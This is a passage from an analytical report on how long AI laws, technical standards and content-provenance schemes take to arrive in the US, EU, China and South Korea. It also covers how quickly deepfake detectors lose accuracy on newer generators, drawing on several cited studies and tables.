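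The bills differ in how many interests they affect. Almost nobody defends publishing fake nudes of a stranger, but a general right over one's likeness affects film studios, record companies, platforms, satirists and the heirs of dead performers, and each wants different exceptions. That probably explains much of the difference in the bills' progress, although the first lady, Melania Trump, also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

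A bill can stall even after one chamber passes it unanimously. In July 2024 the Senate did so with the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The House did not take it up before that Congress ended.

Several other federal measures have taken longer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act to get from proposal to enactment. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted. They found that several enacted measures took over a year, and they give these examples:

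| Measure | What it does about AI | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrology fellowships, in a law on flood forecasting | Names AI as a possible research priority | 664 |
| AI Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | Trains government buyers in AI | 445 |
| Part of the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021 | Changes relevant systems and processes | 435 |

These three examples are not an average, and the longest is a minor research provision that nobody needed urgently, so they cannot show how long Congress takes to address a serious harm. Comparing them with the TAKE IT DOWN Act does show why the starting date matters. That act took 335 days from proposal to enactment, which looks quicker than all three, but victims had by then waited more than seven years.

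Hung and colleagues compare such delays with the gap of less than 100 days between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because a new version number doesn't necessarily mean a new generation of capabilities. They also note that their collection leaves out most general laws, some of which already apply to AI. In the Ohio case, for example, two of the three convictions rested on such laws.

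A law passed quickly may not survive a court challenge. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and the company but argues that Minnesota rushed and wrote a law so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, the state will have to start again.

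### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The AI Act covers AI in almost every part of the economy, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with one harm. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and classed others, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Companies would have to test and document high-risk systems and keep people in charge of them.

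The proposal for the EU's AI Act classified AI mainly by its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months into the negotiations. A week later the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further by adding duties for developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the proposal.

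Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release. These duties were added late to the proposal, but the high-risk duties, which were central to it from the start, still do not apply.

The EU could add general-purpose models to the AI Act only because it had not yet passed the law. If it had passed the Act within 18 months, it would have finished just before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators would have had to reopen the law. A slow process can let legislators cover new AI capabilities that appear while they are still drafting. But this depends on when those capabilities appear, and a legislature that keeps adding to a bill may never finish it.

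### Eight months to postpone a deadline

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the final text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that trouble with technical standards was one reason for the extension.

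The amendment took 247 days, or about eight months, from proposal to publication on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, six days before the original deadline. That was fast compared with the Act itself, which took the same institutions more than three years.

The deadline helps explain the speed. If negotiators had failed to agree, companies would have faced the high-risk duties in August 2026 whether or not they were ready. Most legislation has no such deadline, so delay leaves things as they are. The Omnibus was also much narrower than the Act, and its main purpose was to relax a timetable, which takes less work than inventing new duties.

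Even so, Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's draft. The Commission wanted the duties to apply 6 or 12 months after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss (2026), another law firm, points out that fixed dates give companies certainty but require them to comply even if the standards are unfinished. The Commission also proposed to drop companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but Parliament kept a softer version. During the talks, the Council and Parliament added a ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes, which shows that eight months can be enough to agree on a new prohibition as well as a delay.

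Some systems can stay outside the rules even after the new dates. According to Cuatrecasas, if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. But companies revise AI products often, so the exemption may be short for many of them. Orrick notes that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act.

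Governments are also behind on their own tasks. The Omnibus gives EU countries until August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

### China

China regulates synthetic media mainly through rules that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues with other ministries. These rules bind companies but do not need a vote in the legislature.

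China's rules on online audio and video, issued on 18 November 2019, required providers and users to label material made with deep learning and forbade them to use the technology for fake news. The rules took effect on 1 January 2020, 751 days after Cole's article. Virginia's ban on sexual deepfakes took effect six months earlier, so an authoritarian system is not always the quickest.

Three further sets of rules followed:

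- **Deep synthesis.** These rules cover services that generate or alter faces, voices, text and scenes. The regulator published a draft on 28 January 2022 and the final rules on 25 November, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Anyone offering a tool to edit faces or voices must tell users to get the consent of the person shown.
- **Generative AI.** The regulator published draft measures on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version on 10 July. They took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took almost four times as long.
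- **Labelling.** The regulator published a draft on 14 September 2024 and the final measures on 7 March 2025. Since 1 September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files.

China moved this quickly partly because it writes separate rules for each problem. EU legislators had to cover hiring, policing, medical devices and chatbots in one law, while China's regulator could address chatbots alone and label its rules "interim". It also relaxed its draft in the three months before issuing the final version, for instance by exempting research and other work that does not provide a service to the public.

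China's regulator faces little organised opposition and no court that might strike down its rules. The rules also serve censorship, and the generative AI measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". China has been slower with a general AI law. The government's 2023 legislative plan listed one for submission to the legislature, which had not passed one by the end of 2025.

### South Korea

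South Korea criminalised sexual deepfakes by amending its law on sexual crimes. The amendment took effect on 25 June 2020, 927 days after Cole's article and almost five years before the American federal ban. But prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the images, and the law did not cover people who made them for themselves or only watched them.

In late August 2024, journalists revealed that members of large Telegram groups were swapping sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and soldiers. The National Assembly passed another amendment on 26 September, and it took effect with no grace period on 16 October, about seven weeks after the reports. The amendment removed the need to prove an intent to distribute and made possessing or watching such images punishable by up to three years in prison.

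Legislators could move so fast partly because they were fixing an existing law. The offence and its definitions had been in place for four years, and police and courts knew how to use them. The scandal gave legislators the political will to act, but it also showed the weakness of the 2020 law, which had a gap that stayed open until many more people had been harmed.

The country's general AI law took far longer. Members of the National Assembly introduced the first bills in 2020, but these lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to label deepfakes. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year,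 so there would be none before 2027.

### Where the time goes

The table divides the time each measure took into two periods. Drafting and bargaining runs from the first published bill or draft to signature, and the grace period follows. The table leaves out the time before a proposal because only some of these measures respond to a single harm that can be dated.

| Measure | Proposed | Signed or issued | Duties apply | Days of drafting and bargaining | Days of grace |
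|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 335 | 0 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 335 | 365 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 1,149 | 1,267 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, new timetable | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 231 | 19 |
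| China, deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 301 | 46 |
| China, generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 90 | 36 |
| China, labelling | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 174 | 178 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2020 (first bills) | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | More than four years | 366 |

Once a narrow proposal exists, political systems differ less in speed than their reputations suggest. China's labelling rules took 352 days to go from draft to binding requirement, slightly longer than the American criminal ban took. The EU and South Korea took years to agree on their general AI laws.

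Grace periods vary most, from nothing to almost three and a half years, depending on what the law requires. A ban on an act can apply at once, while companies that had to build something, such as a removal process or a labelling system, got six months to a year in these cases. The EU's high-risk duties have the longest grace period because companies need detailed instructions for meeting them, which legislators left to standards committees to write.

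## How long do technical standards take?

CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write many of Europe's technical standards, had until 30 April 2025 to finish the standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. They adopted the first one on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months late, and most of the others are still drafts.

Laws rely on standards because legislators can agree on an aim more easily than on a method. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The matching standard sets out what quality management includes, such as how to document an AI product and control changes to it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission says this division of labour dates from 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential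 requirements" and leave the technical details to standards.

Leaving the method to a technical standard should keep a law useful for longer, because experts can revise the standard without changing the law. But even after the law is finished, companies may struggle to follow it until somebody has written the standard.

### From request to legal effect

A European standard that supports a law goes through six steps:

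1. **Request.** The Commission asks the standards organisations to cover particular legal requirements.
2. **Drafting.** Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups write the text. For AI they work in a joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. **Enquiry.** National standards bodies gather public comments and vote on the draft, normally over 12 weeks.
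4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the revised text, normally over eight weeks.
5. **Publication.** Companies can now buy the standard and follow it.
6. **Citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

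The two votes take about 20 weeks, so most of the time goes on drafting and answering comments. Consensus here means that nobody is still pressing a serious objection, which is harder to reach than a majority. Many of the experts also have other jobs. The Commission cannot break a deadlock by writing the text itself. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, but they have no vote and take no part in drafting.

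Writing standards for AI was harder than usual. Standards committees often write down methods that engineers already share, but engineers had few agreed methods for measuring bias in an AI system or checking that a person is really supervising it.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the AI Act became law. The early start gave the experts more time, but they had to write methods for a law that legislators were still changing. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to fit the final text.

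In October 2025, almost six months after the deadline, the two organisations took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The organisations aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

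EN 18286, the standard on quality management, appeared first. Except for the two deadlines, its dates come from the Ombudsman, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Event | Date | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends its request | 22 May 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline for the standards | 30 April 2025 | 709 |
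| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 1,116 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 12 July 2026 | 1,147 |
| Original start of the high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,168 |
| EN 18286 takes legal effect, after citation | 14 October 2026 | 1,241 |

EN 18286 covers only one of the Act's requirements, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard took legal effect 73 days after the high-risk duties were first due to begin.

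The remaining standards are further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, shows that in July 2026 experts were still working on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. The draft on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was due on 12 February 2025 but went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts its publication on 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity draft went out about eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027. Both forecast dates are later than the target CEN and CENELEC set in their emergency measures.

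These delays helped to postpone the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to supervise companies. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, but the Omnibus lists those as late too.

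Companies can legally comply without a standard, so the duties could have started on time. But each company would have had to guess what a regulator would accept, and pay lawyers and engineers to defend the guess. Legislators decided that this cost was too high and postponed the duties, which leaves people affected by hiring or credit-scoring systems without the new protections for longer.

The new timetable may also be tight. The Commission took 94 days to give EN 18286 legal effect after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have about three months to use it before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

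### Marks on AI content

Some standards are published quickly but take years to work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft and four other organisations founded in February 2021, published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022. That was seven months before the release of Stable Diffusion, the first item in the earlier list of image, voice and video releases.

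The C2PA specification describes Content Credentials, a record that a camera or program attaches to a file. The record can name the AI system that made a picture and list later edits. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but anyone can delete it, for instance by taking a screenshot. Version 2.0 came out in January 2024. According to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Billo, C2PA announced version 2.3 in February 2026 and added a dedicated field for AI disclosure in version 2.4 in April.

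For a viewer to benefit, the AI company has to attach the record, every program that handles the file has to preserve it, and the platform has to read it and show a label. Recent tests found that the last part often fails:

- In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only one told users that it was artificial. The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, notes that Content Credentials are voluntary and "effectively useless" if platforms do not adopt them.
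- The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 516 test posts in Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. Five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI material, although technology companies had been promising such labels for two years.
- In March 2026 Indicator tried again with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* calls the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming". LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but even they labelled only some of the material.

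One cause is that companies use different marks. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's image generator writes a label into a standard field for photo information. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images as artificial, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put their labels in C2PA records instead. A platform that checks for only one kind of mark will therefore miss images correctly labelled with another.

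C2PA wrote its specification in about 11 months, but more than four years later platforms still did not show the marks reliably. On the five-date scale used to time a response, the standard was "adopted" in January 2022 and was not fully "in force" by March 2026. All seven steps in image, voice and video misuse listed earlier happened between those two dates.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer generators of text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

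A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duty began. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), companies that sign agree to use both a signed record like C2PA's and a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. A screenshot loses the record but may keep the watermark.

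Article 50(2) puts the duty on the companies that run generators, but the tests above found failures on the platforms. The article does not require social networks to look for marks or display them, although the EU's Digital Services Act can require the largest platforms to take steps against deepfakes. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data. China's labelling rules already require platforms to check for hidden marks. Billo reports that the regulator took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026, about seven months after those rules took effect.

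Watermarking is harder to enforce with open-weight models. Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark, but users could switch it off by removing a line. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show where a picture came from, and people who want to identify unmarked fakes need other kinds of detectors.

### A threshold overtaken by technique

A technical rule can also be ready on time but become less useful when developers change their methods. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. Legislators could justify this threshold because more training computation had generally produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate the amount of computation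 before a model is finished.

A common approximation for the computing power that training takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

Answering a question takes about 2 × N operations per token. If the same model writes 1,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it first reasons through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many and may give a much better answer. Researchers call this inference-time scaling. The extra computing doesn't count towards the threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that inference-time scaling may undermine rules based on training compute.

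Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. Nine months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The duties that depend on the threshold began almost eleven months after that release.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 from a base model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The further training that produced R1 was small by comparison.

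The threshold has some value, since developers still use very large training runs to make their strongest models. The Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and change the threshold without a new law. But someone has to notice the problem and act each time, which removes much of the appeal of an automatic test. Legislators have not found an equally simple replacement. When California passed a law on advanced models in September 2025, a year after o1-preview was released, it also used a training threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations.

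### What faster documents give up

Consensus committees are not the only people who can write technical rules, and the alternatives are much quicker:

| Document | Who wrote it | Start of work | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification 1.0 | An industry group | February 2021 | January 2022 | About 11 months |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Independent experts | 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 283 days |
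| EU code on marking AI content | Independent experts | 5 November 2025 | 10 June 2026 | 217 days |
| EN 18286 on quality management | CEN and CENELEC | 22 May 2023 (request) | July 2026 | About 38 months |

Experts working at the pace of the marking code could write a new set of rules for each capability generation in images, voices or video, except where generations follow each other most quickly. A small group can move fast because it doesn't need the agreement of national bodies across Europe. Even so, the code for general-purpose models missed its legal deadline by more than two months, though it came out three weeks before the duties it supports began to apply.

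Companies get less legal protection from a code than from a harmonised standard. The Omnibus describes the EU's codes as having "limited legal effect" because they do not give a presumption of conformity. A company can use an approved code to show that it complies with the law, but it can be less sure that a regulator will accept its methods. It can also refuse to sign, as Meta did with the code for general-purpose models in July 2025. The law still applied to Meta, but regulators had to judge its methods individually.

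Setting standards faster can also reduce outsiders' influence. Members of an industry group can choose a design that suits their own products, and companies outside the group may see little reason to adopt it. CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures carry a milder form of this risk, because critics of a draft that skips the formal vote have to wait for the next version to have their comments addressed.

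The slower process does not guarantee balance, however. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It had asked the Commission which organisations the experts in JTC 21 worked for, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are made.

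## How soon do detection tools go out of date?

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that caught 98.7% of the fake videos in one collection but only 64.2% of those in the collection's next version, which dates from about eight months later.

People rely on such detectors for fakes that carry no watermark or provenance record.

### What a detector learns

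Most detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of items labeled real or fake. Training adjusts the network's weights until the fakes get higher scores than the real items. Developers don't specify which features to look for. The network may learn to detect a faint seam around a swapped face, or a grid-like pattern that some image generators leave in the pixels.

New generators often lack the traces that older ones left. Sometimes developers have fixed a visible fault. Early deepfakes blinked unnaturally, so researchers built detectors that checked blinking, but later generators largely overcame the problem. In other cases the new generator works differently. The grid-like pattern is typical of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, and the diffusion models that followed often don't produce it. A detector that finds none of the traces it was built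 to find will usually classify the fake as real.

Two numbers describe how well a detector works in use:

- **Recall** is the share of fakes that it flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of real items that it wrongly flags.

Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector labels an item fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real items. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing.

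If detectors fail on a new generator because its output lacks the traces they rely on, their recall should fall but their false-positive rate should stay about the same, since real photographs and videos have not changed.

### From one version to the next

Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams. The first version came out in August 2024 and the second in April 2025. Each contains more than ten thousand videos of about 200 people, and the two versions show different people. Nobody appears in both the training and the test videos, so the detector could not succeed by memorising faces.

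The team trained one detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Version 1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 99.7% |
| Version 1 | Version 2 | 64.2% | 4.2% | 90.2% |
| Version 2 | Version 2 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | 97.8% | 24.2% | 94.5% |

As expected, the older detector's recall fell sharply and its false positives rose slightly. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake. The detector would miss one fake if they were all of a familiar kind, but if they were newer it would miss 36 and wrongly flag about 420 real videos. Staff who review only the flagged videos could not tell that more than a third of the fakes had got through.

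Retraining restored performance completely when there were enough new examples. Adjusting the old detector worked best when the new data included fakes of only a few dozen people. With about 100 people or more, it was better to start from a general image-recognition network, because what the old detector had learned interfered with the new training. This mattered most for avatars, which are videos made from a single photograph. With half of the new data, starting from the old detector gave an F1 score of 61.7% on avatars, compared with 81.2% when starting from the general network. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

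Richings and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to six months of progress in deepfakes, but several of the tools behind the newer fakes are not new. SimSwap, a face-swapping program used for version 2 of the test set, appeared at the same 2020 conference as Wav2Lip, a lip-syncing program used for version 1. Three other tools used for version 2 (Diff2Lip, INSwapper and LivePortrait) also came out before August 2024. Together with SimSwap, they made about 47% of the fakes in version 2. The mix of fakes also changed, with avatars making up about half of the fakes in version 2 and none in version 1.

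The detector trained on version 2 wrongly flagged 24% of the real videos in version 1. Since no generator was used to make those videos, the two versions must also differ in other ways, perhaps in the people or the recording conditions, which may explain some of the drop in recall. The study shows that a detector can fail on fakes unlike those it trained on, but not that detectors last eight months, because one trained on more of the tools available in 2024 might have done better.

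### Seven years of fakes in order

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors over a much longer period. The team, mostly at Sapienza University of Rome, arranged six collections of fakes by publication date, from July 2018 to February 2024. They then simulated giving a detector a small update every month, using the fakes available at the time.

This approach is called continual learning. The main difficulty is that a network tends to forget old fakes as it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, replay, mixes some stored examples into each update. Another limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier fakes. Fontana and colleagues used more than 600 simulations to test eight update methods on four networks small enough to run on a phone.

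The updates were quick and worked fairly well on the kinds of fakes the detectors had already been trained on. The best combination ended with an AUC of 93.2% across the six collections, compared with 96.0% for full retraining. Fully retraining one of the networks took about 52 hours on a single graphics card, while all of its monthly updates together took at most 18 minutes.

However, average AUCs were between about 47% and 57%, close to guessing, on collections that had not yet appeared at each point in the simulation. Fontana and colleagues concluded that every generator leaves its own signature, and that what a detector learns about one generator does not transfer to the next.

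They also estimated how quickly any remaining ability disappears. For each detector, they compared how far its AUC was above 50% on the next collection and on the one after that. On average, the second figure was 0.54 times the first. If the same factor applies at every step, the AUC after *k* more steps is

AUC(k) = 50% + (AUC(0) − 50%) × 0.54^k

For example, a detector with an AUC of 90% on the next generator is 40 points above guessing. One generator later, it is 21.6 points above, with an AUC of about 72%. The AUC falls to about 62% after two generators and about 56% after three, at which point the detector is close to useless.

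The starting point in this example is hypothetical, since the simulated detectors' best AUC on the next collection was 59.4%. Scores this low make the factor of 0.54 fragile, because it is an average of ratios between small margins above 50%. If a detector scores 51% and then 50.5%, the ratio is 0.5, but both scores could be due to chance.

The number of simulations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Six collections provide only four points at which a detector has at least two later collections, however many simulations the researchers run. The intervals between collections range from months to more than two years, so the factor can't be converted into an annual rate of decay.

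A newer collection also doesn't always contain images from a newer generator. The last collection contains images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the one before it included images from both that version and the later 2.0. Detectors that failed on the last collection were failing on a different kind of picture. Earlier in the sequence, the fakes changed from swapped faces to wholly generated scenes, a much bigger change than a new version of the same tool.

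Larger networks might also do better. Even when Fontana and colleagues fully retrained their weakest network on all six collections, its AUC was only 72.6%. Their results are good evidence that small detectors with narrow training can't generalize to new kinds of fake, but the 0.54 figure doesn't apply to detectors in general.

### New videos and circulating images

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests larger detectors on more recent fakes. The team collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public, made 2,420 fake ones with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, and tested nine published detectors on them. Two of the detectors had AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an older benchmark of swapped and animated faces, but 49.8% and 63.1% on the new videos. The best of the nine, which members of the same team had built, reached 69.7%. Volunteers recognised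 52.6% of the fakes.

All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while the new videos are entirely generated. The two high scores suggest that the type of fake matters more than its age, because the older benchmark dates from 2025 and the detectors could still recognise fakes of the kind in their 2019 training data.

*VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of this. A detector called Effort had an average AUC of 40.9% across the DF26 generators when trained on the 2019 faces. Sun's team retrained the same design on videos from Open-Sora, a generator not in DF26, and its average rose to 70.4%. The two teams prepared the videos differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of almost 30 points is hard to explain by preparation alone.

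Retraining doesn't always help, though. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on fakes from one new generator at a time and tested each version on all seven. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 fakes raised the detector's average AUC from 76.0% to 82.3%, with scores above 93% on three commercial generators not included in its training. Training on Wan 2.2 fakes barely changed the average, and training on LTX 2.3 fakes lowered it to 72.3%. A company that retrains its detector on the first new fakes it finds could make the detector worse.

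Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, studied a more dangerous kind of video, fake footage of real crises. Their benchmark, RA-Bench, pairs 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters with 16,056 fakes made with nine AI video generators. Each fake starts from the first frame of a real clip, as a forger might start from a news photograph.

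Seven established detectors had AUCs from 67.6% to 98.6% on public test sets. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, compared with 5% for flagging videos at random at the same rate.

The public test sets contain different material, so the drop does not measure ageing alone. In a separate comparison, the seven detectors did even worse on videos made from text alone, with an average AUC of 33.4%, so the real first frame is not the main cause. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media, the average recall of another group of detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. A detector may therefore fail on a shared copy even if it recognises the original.

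*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied still images from real misinformation. It used Community Notes, which lets X users correct misleading posts, to find 10,866 AI-generated images posted on the platform between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, it included an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions.

| System | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
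|---|---|---|
| RINE, a specialised detector | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free, a specialised detector | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3, a general-purpose AI model | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, a general-purpose AI model | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False-positive rates stayed roughly stable, which is what we would expect if the detectors were missing traces they used to find. The rates were also high, with RINE wrongly flagging about 31% of real images over the whole period, so by late 2025 it was only slightly better than flagging images at random. One of the study's authors helped build RINE, so the study is unlikely to be biased against it.

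The table shows that the same detectors perform worse on recent images than on older ones. It doesn't show how each detector's performance declined after release, because RINE dates from 2024 and B-Free from 2025. The true recall may be even lower, because the collection includes only fakes that somebody noticed.

This decline took almost three years, while the Turing Institute's detector lost a similar amount of recall between two versions of a collection. The mix of fakes probably explains the difference. People keep posting images from old generators after new ones appear, so a detector's average performance on a social network can fall slowly even if it fails on each new generator immediately.

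### Detectors that last longer

Some detectors do much better on generators they have never seen. FOX is an image detector from Imperial College London and the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Greece, which also produced RINE. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues built it on DINOv3, a large network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled images (*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, 2026).

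Their main idea was to train it on fakes as little as possible, since long training makes a network more likely to memorise the marks of particular generators. They left DINOv3's weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights for one pass through the data. They periodically tested the detector on Chameleon, an outside collection of AI images, and kept the version that did best.

FOX had an average AUC of 96.1% across 33 generators that were not in its training data. For the 14 released after Chameleon became public in December 2024, the average was 93.4%, or 2.7 points lower. Four other detectors, retrained on the same data and selected in the same way, averaged between 82.5% and 88.8% on those 14. All of these results are far above the near-random scores in Fontana and colleagues' simulations, and they suggest that some detection ability carries over from one generator to the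 next.

FOX's developers tested it themselves and selected the detector using data from December 2024. But its training data included some images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which came out in 2025, so some of the 14 "newer" generators may be older than some of the training data.

Despite its average, FOX also failed on some of the 14 generators. On FLUX.2 Klein, its AUC was 53.6%. On Adobe's Firefly, the AUC was 90.0%, but only 58.7% of FOX's verdicts were correct at the standard threshold. FOX ranked most Firefly images above real ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Most users see only a detector's verdict, so for them this is a failure too.

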